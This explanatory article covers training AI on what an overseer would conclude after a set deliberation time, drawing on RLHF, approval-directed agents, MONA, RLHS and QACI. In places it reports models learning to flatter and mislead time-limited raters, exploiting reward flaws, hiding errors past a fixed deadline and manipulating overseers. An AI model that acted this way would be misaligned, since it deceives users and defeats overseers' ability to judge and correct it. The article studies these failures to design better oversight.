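# Training AI on what an overseer would conclude after a fixed amount of further deliberation

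## What it means to train on a judgment made after more thought

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings. People rate a system's output, and training pushes the system toward output they would rate highly. Training on deliberation uses the rating a person would give after a set amount of further thought, such as ten minutes, a day or a month, instead of their first reaction.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) describes a student who gets lecture recommendations from a site like YouTube. A lecture may seem useful after 30 seconds, but five hours of tracking down its sources may show that it is full of errors. Clicks and likes mostly reflect the 30-second judgment, so a recommender that learns from them will keep recommending the lecture, even though the student would rather have the judgment of someone who had checked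 the sources. The two judgments often agree, for example when a lecture is inaudible or off topic.

The obvious reason to settle for the quick verdict is that it takes much less time. A million ratings at 30 seconds each take about 8,300 hours, a year's work for four people. At five hours each, they take five million hours, a year's work for about 2,500 people.

### How a rating becomes a training target

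The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect people's preferences between outputs, typically by showing two answers and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then they let the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use that check as the reward, so human judgment matters most where no such check exists.

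The overseer is the person or group whose judgment defines what the system learns. The training target is the quantity that the model learns to match or maximize. Neither definition requires the overseer's judgment to be correct. In practice, as Lambert points out, the preferred answer is often only the best of those offered, and all of them can be wrong.

The definitions don't mention time either, but every rating takes some time to make, probably a few seconds for a thumbs-up in a chat window. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a week-old update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the model had started to flatter people. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

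Long-term satisfaction differs somewhat from a slow judgment, though. Someone who tires of flattery after a month has had a month of experience with the model, but may never have thought any further about a particular reply. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) also draws on this kind of later evidence, and proposes asking people for a judgment immediately and again after they have seen the consequences. Extra deliberation can include research and discussion, but it need not include finding out how things turned out.

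Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: the reward developers want, such as correctness, which usually takes experts with no time limit to establish; the rating a person gives under time pressure; and the learned proxy that stands in for that rating during training. They trained models with RLHF, then gave people 3 minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or 10 minutes to judge a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

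The study doesn't isolate the effect of short deadlines. People judged the models under the same time limit before and after training, and the reward model behind the rise from 41% to 65% was trained on ratings from people who had no time limit. The result shows that a model can get better at winning approval from time-limited judges without getting better at the task, but it doesn't show whether more time would have closed the gap.

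### Notation, and Alice's four claims

Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for person u's judgment on question q after time t. In their data, the judgment is a probability and t only labels a fast, medium or slow round, but the notation works equally well with t in seconds and with other kinds of judgment, such as a rating of how good an action is.

Now fix a time budget T, the extra deliberation time the overseer gets before the judgment counts. The budget-indexed target is

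h(q, u, T).

The same person can answer the same question differently after T = 10 minutes of thought than after T = 1 day, so a developer has to choose which T sets the training target. The quick judgment is the answer after a short time, and the slow judgment is the answer after a long time. The revision is the difference between a later and an earlier answer, h(q, u, T) − h(q, u, t).

T measures how long the overseer thinks and is independent of how far into the future the question extends. A discussion headed *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with AlphaZero, the chess-playing program. AlphaZero's neural network proposes a next move immediately, and a long search through possible continuations may lead to a different one. Both moves answer the short-range question of what to play now, but only the second takes a lot of computation.

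In the 2017 slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans illustrates the notation with an imaginary judge called Alice. At four points in the first nine minutes, and again after long research (Evans suggests five days), she gives the probability that each of four political claims is true. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | After long research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
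| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More time makes no difference on the last claim, so a 20-second label would be as good as a five-day one. On the Rubio claim, most of the change comes between 320 and 540 seconds. The Keynesian claim is the awkward one for anyone designing a test, because Alice gives the same answer four times in a row and then changes her mind.

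### The target, the limit and the truth

The first row shows the difference between three things that people easily confuse. Mitt Romney, a former governor of Massachusetts, said in 2012 that he had cut the state's government, not just slowed its growth. The target is 20% with T = 320 seconds and 25% with T = 540 seconds. Both are good targets in the sense that Alice would give those answers, but the one from the longer budget happens to be further from her final answer after research.

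The limit is the value that Alice's answers approach, and then stay near, as the budget grows:

lim h(q, u, T) as T → ∞.

The table does not show any limit that her judgment might approach with more research. Her answer after five days is 0%, but on a sixth day she might find a way of counting state spending that gives Romney a case. She might also go back and forth indefinitely, in which case there is no limit.

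The truth depends on whether Massachusetts government shrank under Romney, on some agreed measure. Alice could settle on 0% for good and still be wrong, for instance if every source she trusts repeats the same bad figure. Her judgment would then have a limit, but more time would not help her.

Evans gives two reasons for not training on the truth directly. The first is that the slow judgments of most interest depend on what people prefer, so they aren't objectively true or false. The usefulness of a lecture, for example, depends partly on who is watching it. The second is that even for political claims, the labels that stand in for truth are the judgments of experts, some of whom are mistaken. Evans and colleagues took their labels from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and remark that this "ground truth" is just an especially slow judgment by an expert. In the notation, it is h(q, u, T)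 with a different u and a larger T.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell consider defining alignment in terms of the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium. It requires more than letting T grow without limit, since Alice would still have only her own sources and blind spots. Irving and Askell doubt that the idea is well defined for actual humans, and they expect that people would still disagree at reflective equilibrium. They also set aside what is good in some objective sense, whether or not anyone recognizes it, because nobody can yet use it as a training target.

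A finite budget is appealing mostly because it is less ambitious than asking what Alice would conclude with unlimited time. Someone can give Alice a day, write down her answer, and compare it with what the model produced, but nobody can give her unlimited time to run the same test.

### From an agent that seeks approval to the prediction of slow judgments

The idea goes back to an essay that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published in December 2014. Most worries about advanced AI concerned agents that pursue their own goals, and Christiano wanted an alternative to them. In the version preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

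Christiano makes the recipe more definite by supposing that Arthur can put a question to a system that assigns probabilities to sentences. Suppose Hugh understood the situation, had to rate action a on a scale from 0 to 1, and had a few hours to decide. What would he answer? Arthur asks this about every available action. If qₐ stands for "how good is action a?", Arthur picks the a that maximizes

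E[h(qₐ, Hugh, T)], with T = a few hours.

The E stands for expected value, which Arthur uses because he can't be sure what Hugh would say. This makes the choice of rating scale matter. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. It works better if Hugh's ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be. For example, if Hugh rates needless waiting 0.995, because it does little harm, and driving into a collapse 0, then waiting has an expected rating of about 0.995, slightly higher than the 0.99 for driving.

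Hugh, the overseer, does not actually rate anything. The few hours of deliberation are hypothetical, so one person could oversee many agents, with more time assumed for each decision than anyone has. Christiano limited the time to hours partly because he was concerned that very long reflection might change the overseer's priorities.

Arthur needs some way to learn what Hugh would say. Owain Evans, then at Oxford, and the research organization Ought worked on this problem. Evans's slides cite Christiano's agent and describe one that takes whichever action would get the highest approval after, for example, five days of thought. Easily collected signals such as quick judgments or advertising revenue correlate with that approval. An agent that optimizes them might do well at first, but Evans expected the signals and the approval to diverge eventually. The proposal was to keep the slow judgment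 as the target and use the easily collected signals only as evidence about it. This meant collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow judgment so that no one has to spend the time making it.

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project to distillation, which trains fast models to predict human judgments strengthened by a separate process called amplification. While amplification is still weak, this training is much like predicting slow judgments. Evans and colleagues warn that the paper's dataset is unlikely to be a good testing ground, partly because quick and slow answers differed less than they had hoped.

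### An overseer can only approve of what the overseer understands

Christiano wanted the extra hours because Arthur acts only on what looks good to Hugh, so the decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two allows. When Arthur plays chess this way, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good moves. Past a certain point, improving Arthur doesn't improve the play. Giving Hugh longer to think might, and so might having Hugh consider smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, in more depth than any real player could.

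*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a more recent method from Google DeepMind, depends on the same kind of approval. It trains an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later on. The agent never learns from what happens later, so it has no incentive to set up a multi-step scheme that exploits a flaw in the reward, and all its foresight has to come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues note that producing this approval can take a lot of resources, and could involve prediction markets or entire research projects, because training can happen offline rather than during a live decision. MONA does not address single actions that look better than they are. Catching those depends on how well the overseer understands the action, and more thinking time is one of the few ways to improve that understanding.

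The restriction can also rule out good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will miss good strategies that no human can understand, along with the harmful ones, and for that reason they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

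Steven Byrnes rejects most of Christiano's later algorithms but thinks the approval idea may be worth saving. He raises the same point in *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026). A capable agent would consider billions or trillions of plans, far too many for people to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for the supervisor. If the agent is inventing new technology, the supervisor may not even know what the terms in a plan mean, and a faithful imitation of the supervisor would lack that knowledge too. A long enough deliberation budget would let the supervisor learn the physics, but the predictor would then have to predict what the supervisor would think after learning it, which is much harder than imitating the supervisor as they are now.

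## Specifying the overseer, the conditions and the time allowed

A target such as "the rating Hugh would give after a few hours" leaves a lot unspecified. Hugh might spend those hours alone with a notepad, or with a search engine and three colleagues, and his ratings could easily differ. The notation h(q, u, T) includes the question, the person and the time budget, but not the conditions in which the person thinks. A developer has to settle all four before collecting labels, or two labels for the same question may not measure the same thing.

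### Whose judgment, and with what help

The simplest overseer is one named person. If the question is which lecture a particular student would find useful, the overseer has to be that student. One person is also easy to test, because a developer can ask them again. But the model will learn that person's mistakes too.

An expert may spot a flaw in ten minutes that a layperson would miss after a week, so choosing a more expert overseer is often more efficient than raising T. Expertise helps less when the answer depends on what people want. A statistician can tell the student whether a lecture's figures are correct, but not whether the lecture is worth an evening.

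A panel averages out individual mistakes, and its disagreements show which questions are ambiguous. It also needs a rule for combining answers. If three members rate an action 0, 0 and 90, the mean is 30, which none of them believes, and the median is 0, which ignores whatever the third member noticed. Letting them discuss the action first may fix this, or may just lead the others to adopt the most confident member's answer.

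The choice of aids matters about as much. With no aids, the label reflects what the overseer already knows and can work out. Search lets the overseer check claims against sources, and experiments let them find out things nobody has written down, such as whether a program runs. Colleagues can catch mistakes, but with enough of them the overseer is a panel rather than one person.

AI assistants could help the overseer most. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano lets Hugh, the human overseer, consult Arthur, the AI agent, while rating Arthur's proposals. He argues that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, and that as Arthur improves, Hugh and Arthur together become better at rating. But the label then depends on which version of Arthur was helping. An assistant that shares the trained model's blind spots will miss the same errors,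 and even an honest assistant affects the result by what it brings up first. The specification should therefore identify the assistant as precisely as it identifies the human overseer.

### What counts as four hours

A four-hour budget can mean a maximum, a required amount of work, or a period of elapsed time. If it is a maximum, overseers stop when they feel done. This saves time on easy questions, such as the claim that Obama would enforce Sharia law, which Alice needed less than an hour to reject. But someone paid per label will tend to stop early, and a "four-hour" label may reflect only 20 minutes of thought. Requiring the full four hours makes labels more comparable, but some of that time will be padding.

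Calendar time lets overseers sleep on a question, wait for a colleague's reply or leave a program running overnight. But it is the least reliable measure of how much thinking they do, since an overseer given a month may not start until the last afternoon.

AI assistants make all these measures less informative. A thousand copies of an assistant can read more in ten minutes than a person can in a month, so a budget that allows assistants needs to limit computation as well as hours.

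### Thinking further, or waiting to see what happens

The overseer might also learn how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) argues for this because, when raters have to guess the consequences of advice, training favors advice that makes them expect good results, which leads to flattery and deception. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimizes for it. An earlier workshop version of the paper argues that simply delaying the feedback helps.

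The later method avoids the wait by having a model simulate plausible consequences, which the rater sees before giving a rating. In the published version, *RLHS* (2026), models trained this way gave substantially better advice about purchases, restaurants and online courses than models trained with ordinary RLHF.

Judging advice in hindsight can be unfair, because a restaurant recommendation can be sensible given everything anyone knew and still lead to a bad meal. Simulated outcomes are also only as good as the model that produces them, and a model that overlooks a danger will probably leave it out of the simulation too. Using real outcomes avoids that problem but brings back the incentive that MONA removes, because a system can get a high rating by arranging what the overseer later sees.

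### An action, a fact or a whole future

When the question is factual, an overseer uses extra time mostly for checking, but judging an action also requires comparing alternatives and deciding what matters. Judging a whole future is much harder. Christiano points out in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that the future may span billions of years and contain worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. People would probably have to learn more than humanity now knows and become very different, wiser people to evaluate it. Nobody can deliberate for that long, which is one reason Christiano asks the overseer about actions.

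### Three ways to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed T. The overseer answers at four hours, and that answer is the label.

The overseer could instead stop when their view settles. To make this precise, a developer picks a tolerance ε and a window w, and takes the answer at the earliest time t ≥ w for which

|h(q, u, s) − h(q, u, t)| ≤ ε for every s between t − w and t.

In words, the overseer stops once the answer has stayed put for w hours.

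The last option is to draw T at random, without letting the system know the draw when it produces its output. If p(t) is the probability of drawing t, the system's expected reward is

Σ p(t) h(q, u, t).

Suppose an overseer rates two research summaries from 0 to 1. The polished summary contains a serious error that takes three hours to find, so the overseer gives it 0.9 before finding the error and 0.2 afterwards. The plain summary is accurate and gets 0.7 throughout.

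| Stopping rule | Polished, wrong | Plain, accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed T = 2 hours | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fixed T = 4 hours | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Stop once the rating has held for an hour | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| T = 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours, equally likely | 0.55 | 0.7 |

A fixed T rewards whatever looks best at T. An error that takes T plus five minutes to find costs the system nothing.

Ending deliberation when the overseer's view settles saves time on easy questions, but it rewards outputs that give the overseer no reason to keep looking. Deliberation would also have ended too early on Alice's Keynesian claim. Some views never settle, so the rule still needs a time limit.

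Choosing T at random rewards outputs that the overseer would rate well at many different times, and it leaves the system no single deadline to aim for. The result still depends on the odds. If three of the four possible draws came before the three-hour mark, the polished summary would average 0.725 and score highest. It is also odd to call the average a judgment, since the overseer never thinks the polished summary deserves 0.55.

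### Christiano's case for a few hours

Christiano's 2014 essay on approval-directed agents gives a reason not to make T as long as possible, though the table might suggest doing so. He worried that very long deliberation could lead him to conclusions he would not expect now, because the thinking itself could change his priorities. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

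He did not expect a few hours of deliberation to change his values or beliefs much, because a period that short is close to ordinary life. Short periods are also easier to predict and leave less time for unanticipated lines of thought. He suggested that one could probably define something like "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". The normal conditions matter because even a few hours in a strange enough thought experiment might change someone's priorities.

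He didn't mean the budget to stay there. As AI systems improve, developers would move to more powerful and perhaps more exotic overseers in small steps, with the help of better assistants at each step. Each small step would be more predictable than one big jump. For example, a developer could start at 4 hours and double the budget only after checking what changed. Six doublings give 256 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. The essay requires each overseer to approve of the next one and be able to recognize a real improvement. That guards against sudden changes better than slow ones, since a series of steps that each look fine can still end somewhere the first overseer would have rejected.

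The argument is about predictability, and it doesn't show that a shorter deliberation gives a better answer. If someone changes their priorities after a month of thought, their thinking may have gone wrong or they may have noticed something important, and a short time limit excludes both possibilities.

A short time limit also does little to protect against manipulation, which could happen in the first minute. Arbital acknowledges that a system trained on approval may produce proposals so heavily optimized that merely viewing them distorts the overseer's judgment.

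### Is a few hours enough?

Some questions need longer. Checking the lecture in the opening example took five hours. An experiment may take three days to run, but waiting for it requires little more of the overseer's attention. If the overseer would first have to learn a field of physics, finding a physicist makes more sense. These remedies work less well for a question like whether to move to another country, because the person may need months to find out what they want, and nobody else can do that for them.

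Christiano in effect replies that the overseer needs less knowledge than one might think to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide it: "I need to know everything that AI system knows — and nothing more."

His example has an AI choosing between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. People could work out which one with enough reflection, but to get the AI to choose well, they only need to judge which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence and thinking time. If they have at least as much evidence and time as the AI, predicting their judgment guides the AI's choice as well as predicting where the diamond is.

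A standard fact about probability shows why. Let D mean "the diamond is in box A". Suppose the overseer's rating of A is the probability of D given the overseer's information, which includes everything the AI knows. If both reason correctly from the same starting assumptions, then

E[P(D | overseer's information) | AI's information] = P(D | AI's information).

The left side is the rating the AI expects A to get, and the right side is the AI's probability that A holds the diamond. The two are equal, so the AI picks the box it thinks is more likely to hold the diamond.

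Training an AI on what the overseer would conclude fails when the AI knows something the overseer doesn't. Suppose a diamond is in either box A or box B. The AI has scanned the boxes and is 90% sure that the diamond is in B. The overseer has seen only a label on A, and is 80% sure that the diamond is in A. An AI trained this way will choose A if it can predict the overseer. Giving the overseer another month to think about the label won't help, because the overseer needs the scan.

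The overseer needs to know "nothing more" than the AI system, which makes the task easier, but "everything that AI system knows" can be a huge amount. A model trained on most of the biology literature may recommend a drug for reasons that would take a person years to learn. Arbital relies on AI assistants to close this gap in knowledge. It also notes that producing training labels requires actually carrying out the reflection, which limits it to fairly short interactions, lasting a week, for example, between people and existing AI systems. Christiano calls it "a big open question" whether that leaves people well enough informed.

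### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment and philosophy, raised a more basic problem in a discussion of Stuart Russell's proposal for AI systems that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behavior. One participant thought the proposal was too sensitive to errors in the model of how people act and make mistakes, and preferred approval-directed agents. Dai replied that those agents have a similar problem, because someone has to specify what "considered it at length" means or the system has to learn it, and the system also needs a model of the current person as the starting point for the reflection. It wasn't obvious to Dai that approval-directed agents were much more robust.

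Christiano agrees that the definition is missing. Arbital lists "the user" and "upon reflection" as terms that still need definitions, and describes the second as a tricky philosophical problem. Christiano prefers to avoid this problem by learning from examples. If Hugh actually spends four hours on each of 500 actions, the procedure he followed defines "at length", and nobody has to write a theory of reflection.

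The other participant made a similar point, and added that approval-directed agents should fail more gracefully. A slightly wrong prediction of approval would make the agent less useful, but probably wouldn't turn it against people. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* also argues that a system with even a rough understanding of human preferences will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and that this behavior will eventually correct the system's remaining errors.

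Examples work well for specifying lengths of deliberation that people can actually complete. They work less well for a year of thought, because 500 labels, each produced after four hours, fit many different ideas of what a year would add. The system then has to infer what "at length" means, which was Dai's point. The FAQ's reply depends on how near is near enough, which nobody has measured.

### QACI: what would the person have answered?

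The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) proposal tries to specify the whole reflection in mathematics. Tamsin Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* defines an AI's goal by what a particular person would have written during a particular stretch of time if someone had asked them a different question.

A computer generates a very large random file, called the question, and shows it to the user, who thinks for a set time and then saves an answer. Leake's first description of the scheme gave the user a day, and the dialogue suggests about a week. The AI starts only after the user has saved the answer. Its goal refers to the answer the user *would have* saved if the file had contained, say, a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

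The random data teaches the AI nothing about the user's values. It works like a serial number, so unlikely to occur anywhere else that it picks out this computer at this moment. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, describe the search for it. They consider programs that can find the file in a mathematical description of the world and swap in another file of the same length, and give simpler and faster programs more weight. For a substitute question q′, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

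1. Find the original file q and replace it with q′.
2. Follow the altered world forward to the first properly marked answer.
3. Read that answer as a formula that gives each possible action a score.
4. Combine the scores from all the places where q might be, for example by averaging, and choose an action that scores well.

No real computer could do this exactly, so the AI has to make good guesses. Like Christiano's agent, it scores actions rather than whole futures.

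The interval comes before the launch so that the AI can't influence the answer by manipulating the user. This also ties the AI to the user as they were that week, which raises the worry that it would freeze their values. Leake responds that a reasonable user would ask for a world in which people can go on reflecting.

If a week is too short, the user can answer by requesting another run of the same week and passing on notes about their progress. They can do this as many times as they like, and each run begins with the user's original memories plus the notes. One commenter called the scheme a minor variation on HCH, an idealized tree in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves.

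The chaining undoes part of Christiano's argument for short budgets, because a million weeks of notes may be unpredictable even if each week is predictable. It also makes the simulation worry worse, because the real file was random and a user who finds a readable question in it can infer that they are in the hypothetical version. Leake says the user might go crazy on realizing this, but answers that some people understand the situation well enough to carry on sensibly.

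Leake lists other ways the scheme could fail. A user might get hit by a truck during one of the intervals, so the scheme would run many intervals in parallel and let later copies of the user ignore garbled answers. The search might find the wrong file, or one that a hostile AI planted to take control of the goal. Someone in the hypothetical week might also launch a dangerous AI of their own, a problem Leake leaves open.

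One critic also asked what happens if the mathematics of counterfactuals is wrong, since the AI would have to reason about increasingly strange ones. Several pointed out that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably pursues a goal written as a formula. Another asked what would happen if the user had been Mao Zedong. This critic would rather have the AI defer to a social process that most people could trust than to any one person's reflection.

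QACI is still a theoretical proposal, but it addresses Dai's demand by specifying the person, the room, the week and the form of the answer. Most of the objections concern details that a phrase like "upon reflection" would have left unstated.

### A sample specification: rating a research summary at T = 4 hours

The specification can be much shorter if people can measure the target. Suppose a developer wants a model to summarize machine-learning papers. The following specification would be enough to start collecting labels.

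| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | How good would it be to give this summary to a researcher deciding whether to build on the paper? |
| Scale | 0 to 100. At 100, the researcher would decide as well as if they had read the paper. At 50, gaps would cost them about a day. At 0, an error would cost them months. |
| Overseer | Three researchers who have published on the paper's topic in the past five years and had no part in the paper |
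| Starting point | Each reviewer as they are on the day they receive the summary, before reading the paper |
| Aids | The paper, its code and data, one computer, and web search for material older than the summary |
| AI assistant | One fixed version of a model other than the one in training, with at most 100 queries per reviewer |
| Colleagues | None for the first three and a half hours. Reviewers then read each other's notes. |
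| Time | Four hours of logged work at a desk, within two working days. Breaks and waiting for programs don't count. |
| Stopping rule | Fixed T. Reviewers who feel done early check claims they haven't yet checked. |
| Later outcomes | None. Reviewers don't learn whether anyone built on the paper. |
| Records | Ratings at 10 minutes, 1 hour, 3.5 hours and 4 hours, with reasons |
| Training target | The median of the three ratings at 4 hours |
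| Interruptions | If a reviewer can't finish, a new reviewer starts from the beginning. |
| Raising the budget | For 1 summary in 20, reviewers continue to 16 hours. If the median moves by more than 10 points in over a tenth of these cases, the developer tries T = 8 hours. |

At 500 summaries, the four-hour ratings take 6,000 hours and the longer checks another 900, a year's work for a little over three people.

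The reviewers spend half an hour with each other's notes because the median rating might otherwise not reflect an error that only one of them found. Suppose one reviewer finds a fatal error and rates the summary 10, while the other two miss it and rate it 80 and 85. The median is 80, so the model would learn that the summary was good. Once the other two have read the note about the error, they can check it and change their ratings. Keeping the ratings from 3.5 hours lets the developer see how often that happens, and how often two reviewers persuade a third to abandon a correct rating.

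## How human judgments change with more time

A four-hour rating takes 24 times as long as a ten-minute one, so a developer should pay for it only if the extra time changes people's answers, and ideally improves them. The effect of extra time depends a lot on the question. People get much better at rough estimates within five minutes, but four months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between two groups about threats to humanity.

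### Estimates and political claims, from 5 seconds to 9 minutes

Evans and Ought ran a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants gave the probability that a statement was true, and then answered again at three later deadlines. One task was Fermi estimation, which means working out a rough figure from what you already know. An example is the statement that the production budget of *The Force Awakens* in millions of dollars, minus the value of three dimes and two pennies in cents, minus the top speed of a horsefly, is below 1,343. This must be true whatever the horsefly's speed, because no film has cost anywhere near $1.3 billion. In the other task, participants used a restricted Google search to help them judge political claims that PolitiFact had already checked.

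| | Fermi estimates | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits, counted from the start | 5, 20, 80 and 320 s | 20, 60, 180 and 540 s |
| Accuracy from always giving the commoner answer | 51% | 52% |
| Accuracy of the quickest judgments | 59% | 56% |
| Accuracy of the slowest judgments | 79% | 65% |
| Changes of mind in the second, third and fourth periods | 13%, 13%, 6% | 12%, 11%, 5% |
| Squared error as time increased | Tended to fall | Tended to rise |

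Evans's slides give two different sizes for the pilot. One slide lists about 150 judges and 20,000 judgments for the political claims alone, while a more detailed description lists 250 participants per task and 37,562 responses in all. The second set is more credible because it is consistent with the other reported numbers. If 250 people averaged 24 Fermi questions and 250 averaged 14 political ones, with four answers to each question, there would be 38,000 responses.

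The last row of the table seems to contradict the accuracy figures. Accuracy only depends on which side of 50% an answer falls, but squared error also depends on confidence. If someone gives a claim probability p, the squared error is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. Lower is better, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. Now suppose someone is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives their favored answer a probability c, which is above 50%. Their average squared error is

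a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − 2ac + a.

This is worse than 0.25 whenever c is greater than 2a − 0.5. For someone who is right 65% of the time, that means any confidence above 80%. Someone who is right 79% of the time can't do worse than 0.25 this way, because even complete certainty scores 0.21.

People became much more confident with more time on both Fermi questions and political claims. On Fermi questions, they went from mostly answering 50% to mostly answering 0% or 100%. They were accurate enough to justify a lot of confidence on Fermi questions, but not on political claims. Squared error on Fermi questions fell only for the more accurate participants, and on political claims even the top fifth stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

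A longer budget can make a label better or worse, depending on how the developer uses it. If the model learns only whether the overseer leans toward true or false, the nine-minute political labels are better than the 20-second ones. If it learns the probabilities themselves, the nine-minute labels may be worse. The developer could correct the overconfidence afterwards, for example by changing every 95% to 70% if claims rated 95% are true 70% of the time. The corrected number would be closer to the truth, but it would no longer be the overseer's judgment.

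The change-of-mind figures count only answers that cross from one side of 50% to the other. Moving from 50% to 90% doesn't count, even though it is a large revision and many people started at 50%. The rate at which people changed their minds fell over time. The fourth Fermi period was 16 times as long as the second but had fewer than half as many changes of mind.

Most participants used much less time than they had, so a judgment at the 540-second limit may reflect far less than nine minutes of research. The levelling off in accuracy on political claims could mean that more research wouldn't help, or that people had stopped doing any. The averages may also overstate how well a typical participant did. After the first ten questions, Evans offered more questions only to people who had answered at least 70% correctly, so the better judges contributed more of the data.

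### Volunteers with four to eight minutes

For the 2018 dataset, Evans and colleagues switched from paid workers to volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. They had struggled to find a payment scheme that made people try hard without tempting them to look up the Fermi answers. The volunteers had 15 seconds for a quick Fermi judgment, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. For political claims the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

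More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments, roughly 70% of them on Fermi questions. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, which made it hard to tell skill from luck. Evans and colleagues couldn't rule out that the top two-thirds of participants on Fermi questions were equally skilled.

The slow judgments were only somewhat more accurate on average. Many questions were so easy that people answered with 95% to 100% confidence, and many others were so hard that confidence stayed between 50% and 55%. Extra minutes make little difference in either case. Evans and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that need more thought and research. Each bit of extra work should also improve the answer slightly, because people don't like to keep working when they see no progress.

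Volunteers who were confident at first were also less likely to change their answers. This suggests that one could save time by collecting quick judgments on every question and slow ones only where the overseer is unsure. But on some questions the average squared error was above 0.25, which is worse than if everyone had answered 50%, and confidence on questions like these is a bad reason to stop early.

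The group also asked researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work, which is closer to the kind of judgment a developer would want. Too few volunteers took part to produce a usable dataset.

### Moral dilemmas: the first answer usually stands

Researchers can check people's judgments of political claims against PolitiFact's ratings, but they have no answer key for most questions about what a person should do. Studies of moral judgment can therefore show whether more time changes people's answers, but not whether it improves them.

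According to the influential dual-process theory of moral judgment, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, people's quick emotional reaction is to refuse to harm one person to save several, but slower reasoning may override that reaction. If the theory is right, giving the overseer more time to deliberate should shift the training target toward utilitarian answers, which favor the greater good.

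In *Fast logic?*, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer the same reasoning problems twice. Participants first answered under a tight deadline while doing a second mental task, then answered again with neither constraint. Those who ended up with the logical answer had often given it the first time.

Bago and De Neys's *The intuitive greater good* (2019) applied the method to moral dilemmas in four studies. In one dilemma, water is about to kill 12 people on the upper level of a submarine. You can save them by diverting it to the lower level, where it will kill your brother and three others. Most people who chose to save the greater number after deliberating had made the same choice under pressure. According to the lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, 84.2% of final refusals to sacrifice the smaller group across the four studies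 had also been refusals the first time, and switching was about equally common in both directions.

People might repeat their first answer just to look consistent, so Bago and De Neys had a separate group answer only once, without a deadline. In that group, 85.4% of answers were utilitarian, compared with 84.5% of final answers in the main study. Giving a first answer seems to have made little difference to the final one.

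Experiments that compare different groups, or the same group at different times, have had mixed results. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) put 543 people under time pressure and made 559 wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) gave 119 Japanese students the standard trolley problem, about sacrificing one person to save several. Utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% for intuitive judgments to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reviews earlier experiments, in which time pressure sometimes reduced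 utilitarian answers, sometimes increased them, and sometimes had no effect. In some experiments the effect depended on details such as whether killing one person would save five or 500.

In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene says De Neys makes a compelling case against the idea that fast and slow processes compete. But Greene still thinks, mainly because of studies of people with brain lesions, that these dilemmas set emotional responses against rational ones.

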